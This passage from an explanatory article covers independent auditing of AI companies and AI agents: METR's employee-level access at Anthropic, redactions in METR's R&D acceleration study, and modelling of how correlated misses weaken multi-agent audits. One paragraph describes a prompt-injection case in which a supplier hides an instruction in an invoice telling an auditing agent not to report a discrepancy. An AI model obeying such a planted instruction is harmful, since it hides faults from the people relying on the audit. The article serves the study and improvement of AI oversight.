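In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

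Anthropic is developing three tiers for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

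Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Like those inspectors, METR's researchers have office space and daily access, but Anthropic chose METR, whereas regulators send inspectors whether or not the bank wants them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a company like Anthropic because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

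METR is more financially independent than most paid auditors because it accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing from them. It relies on other funders, and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It also needs AI companies to keep giving it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that wanting good working relationships affected the process, including how readily METR challenged redactions. An evaluator can therefore face some of the same pressure as an auditor paid by its client, even if it takes no fee.

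### Why a redacted report is hard to reproduce

On November 5, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the uncertainty range is roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

This study began before the October arrangement, under looser terms that let Anthropic redact anything not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

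An outsider can't trace the estimate back to data Anthropic has withheld, or re-run tests on models it has not released. Recomputing the estimate from public data may give a different answer. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress has not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

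Even with access to the same evidence, another reviewer might reach a noticeably different figure, and the public has no way to tell how different. METR cautions that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreements within METR's team.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives an example of what the private version of a report can add. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was not false, but someone deciding whether Anthropic had reached a threshold of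 two would have wanted to know how close it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to move faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

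This is a good reason to withhold a description of a training method, but a much weaker one for withholding a summary figure such as 1.97, which gives competitors little they could copy. Where the details do have to stay secret, Anthropic could show the same evidence to a second reviewer who had not seen METR's estimate. If both reached a similar figure, the public would have better grounds for believing it, without Anthropic publishing anything more. The auditor of auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose could carry out these second reviews routinely.

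### AI agents that share the same blind spots

Six people can't read everything a large AI company produces, so reviewers increasingly use AI agents, as METR did at OpenAI. An agent can examine every completed control instead of a sample, and it can interpret records, such as transcripts, that a simple script can't.

However, an AI agent may miss the same faults as the system it checks. Suppose an agent processes a company's invoices, and a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice telling the agent not to report a discrepancy. If the agent follows the instruction, a second agent built on the same model will probably follow it too when it re-checks the invoice. A reviewer might then mistake their matching results for confirmation.

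Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three separate questions.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor share with the system? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model version, instructions, tools and hosting | Almost anyone, including the system itself |
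| 1 | A second team with the same managers | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the company hosting the system, but not the system itself |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited one pays | At most a cloud service | Someone who invents a record before it enters the log, but not someone who edits it later |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor | No AI model and no route to the data | Only someone who defeats the protected hardware behind the attestation |

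If a company won't disclose which model an auditing agent uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness, and averaging the grades would hide it. For example, an audit gets a 0 overall if a regulator appoints the auditor (grade 3) but the auditor uses the same model as the audited system (grade 0) and relies on that system's own account of what it did (grade 0).

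METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would score no more than 1, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts and could have altered them. Nothing suggests that it did. The grade reflects only what a dishonest company could have done undetected, and a careful investigation with a low grade can still be worth reading.

A fixed program that subtracts one time from another shares no AI model with the system it checks, so it can score 3 for shared components. It loses that score if both read the same faulty HR feed. It can also make the same error as the system if one person wrote both programs and misunderstood the 24-hour rule.

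### How much ten agents are worth

Adding more agents helps less than it seems to when they tend to miss the same faults. Let r be the correlation between two agents' misses. It is 0 if one agent's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to convert n agents into an equivalent number of independent ones:

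n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred such agents would count as 1.98, and no number of them would count as more than two.

Correlation between agents' misses has a large effect even with two agents. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both will miss it 1% + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5% of the time. The second agent then catches only 45% of the faults the first one missed, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

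The formula compares the agents' average reliability, so it doesn't give the share of faults that all ten would miss. That share depends on whether some faults are impossible for any of the agents to catch or just difficult. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models in which each agent misses 10% of faults and any two agents' misses have a correlation of about 0.44. With nine agents, the share of faults missed by all nine is 4.6% in one model and 0.9% in the other. Testing agents in pairs can't distinguish the two models, so a developer who wants to know which one applies has to plant faults and test at least three agents together.

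### Which of these results did anyone measure?

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated most of the paper's numbers from values they chose for how often the auditor and the system miss the same faults and how often an auditing team reports what it finds. The table gives the modelled chance that an audit catches and reports a fault the first system missed, for whichever of four kinds of fault it handles worst.

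| Audit | Three grades | Overall grade | Modelled chance for the worst kind of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Outside firm, another vendor's model, tamper-evident logs | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% |
| Internal team, several vendors' models plus fixed checks, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% |
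| Outside firm, several vendors' models plus fixed checks, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, several vendors' models plus fixed checks, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |

The two zeros don't depend on the chosen values, because ordinary logs can't show that an operator has rewritten them. Even a regulator's auditor with excellent tools will miss that fault. The other figures vary with the chosen values. For the two kinds of fault that the first audit can detect, the model gives a 5.9% chance, but reasonable changes to two of the assumptions can move it between 2.0% and 15.7%.

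In the model, a worse audit can also get a higher overall grade. The internal team with attested records scores 1 but does slightly better than the outside firm that scores 2. A buyer who required a grade of at least 2 would reject the better audit, so reports should include all three grades. The model leaves out checking done by people, so it is a poor guide to an audit where staff re-check cases by hand.

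The strongest measured result comes from an earlier study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite. It found that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. Using models from different companies therefore gave much less independence than the number of judges suggests. But the judges scored other models' answers rather than auditing controls, and nobody has yet measured the correlation for audits.

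The paper also reports that a company tested its own verification software on 60 sound cases and got no false alarms. By the zero-failure rule, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.9%. The software was not an AI agent, so the test provides little evidence about how agents would perform.

### How well agents have done so far

*ReproBridge* measured this more directly by having AI agents repeat machine-learning experiments. Its main AI auditor caught 79% of the results that human reviewers judged invalid and rejected very few valid ones. That is accurate enough to narrow down a large set of results, but a reviewer who relied on the auditor alone would have accepted the other 21% of the invalid results.

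Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to find faults in an AI shopping assistant, with and without help from other agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted the report. With this help, the average success rate of the attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks.

The agents' help also made people less careful. They often accepted the agents' verdicts and draft reports with little change, and the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. The experiment was about finding new faults rather than re-checking old results, but the same habit would undermine a re-check, because a person who approves whatever the agent has written is not checking the result independently. The fingerprint examiners who already knew the first examiner's answer had a similar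 problem.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who work on responsible AI at companies. The interviewees wanted to know what the audit had covered, how the agents had produced each finding and whether someone could repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also expected to have to test and maintain the auditing agents themselves. An agent that re-checks controls is another control, so its model version, instructions and transcripts belong in the file.

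### What regulators allow

According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, audit regulators in the UK and the United States expect a named person to issue the audit opinion, even if AI systems produced some of the evidence. The PCAOB stresses that people must still supervise the output of generative AI. Regulators therefore allow agents to do much of the work, provided a person takes responsibility for it.

Supervision is difficult without information on how well the tools perform. The FRC reviewed the six largest UK audit firms in 2025 and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. Only one had any indicators for this.

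Rules on independence mostly concern people and money. ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 international standard for bodies that certify companies' management of AI, requires those bodies to be impartial. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Neither rule covers an auditor who uses the same AI model as the system under audit, so an audit could comply with both and still get a grade of 0 from Ghanem and Al-Bander.

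### Which steps need a person?

Automation works best on steps where a fixed rule gives one right answer, and people have to do more of the work on steps that depend less on such a rule.

| Step | What software or agents can do | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Define a failure and the tolerable rate | Find past cases that the definition would misjudge | Decide, and date the decision |
| Check the list and draw the sample | Compare the list with payroll or usage records, and pick cases at random | Choose the independent source, and explain any differences |
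| Recompute times and scores | Do all of them with a fixed program | Test the program on cases with known answers |
| Retrace results to their sources | Match entries, fingerprints and signatures | Obtain the records from a source that the control's owner doesn't manage |
| Search long transcripts | Read all of them, preferably with a different vendor's model | Read the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest |
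| Explain why a control failed | Suggest causes, and find evidence for and against each | Judge the explanations, and interview staff |
| Decide what the public may see | Find passages that may be confidential | Weigh the harm of disclosure against what readers need |
| Issue the opinion | Draft it | Sign it, or refuse to |

The person's share of the work can be small. Suppose an agent re-checks all 300 account closures, reports 12 mismatches and passes the other 288. A person could re-check all 12 and a random sample of 51 from the 288. If the agent had wrongly passed 15 or more, the sample would include at least one of these errors about 95% of the time. A colleague should shuffle the 63 cases together and remove the agent's verdicts before the person sees them.
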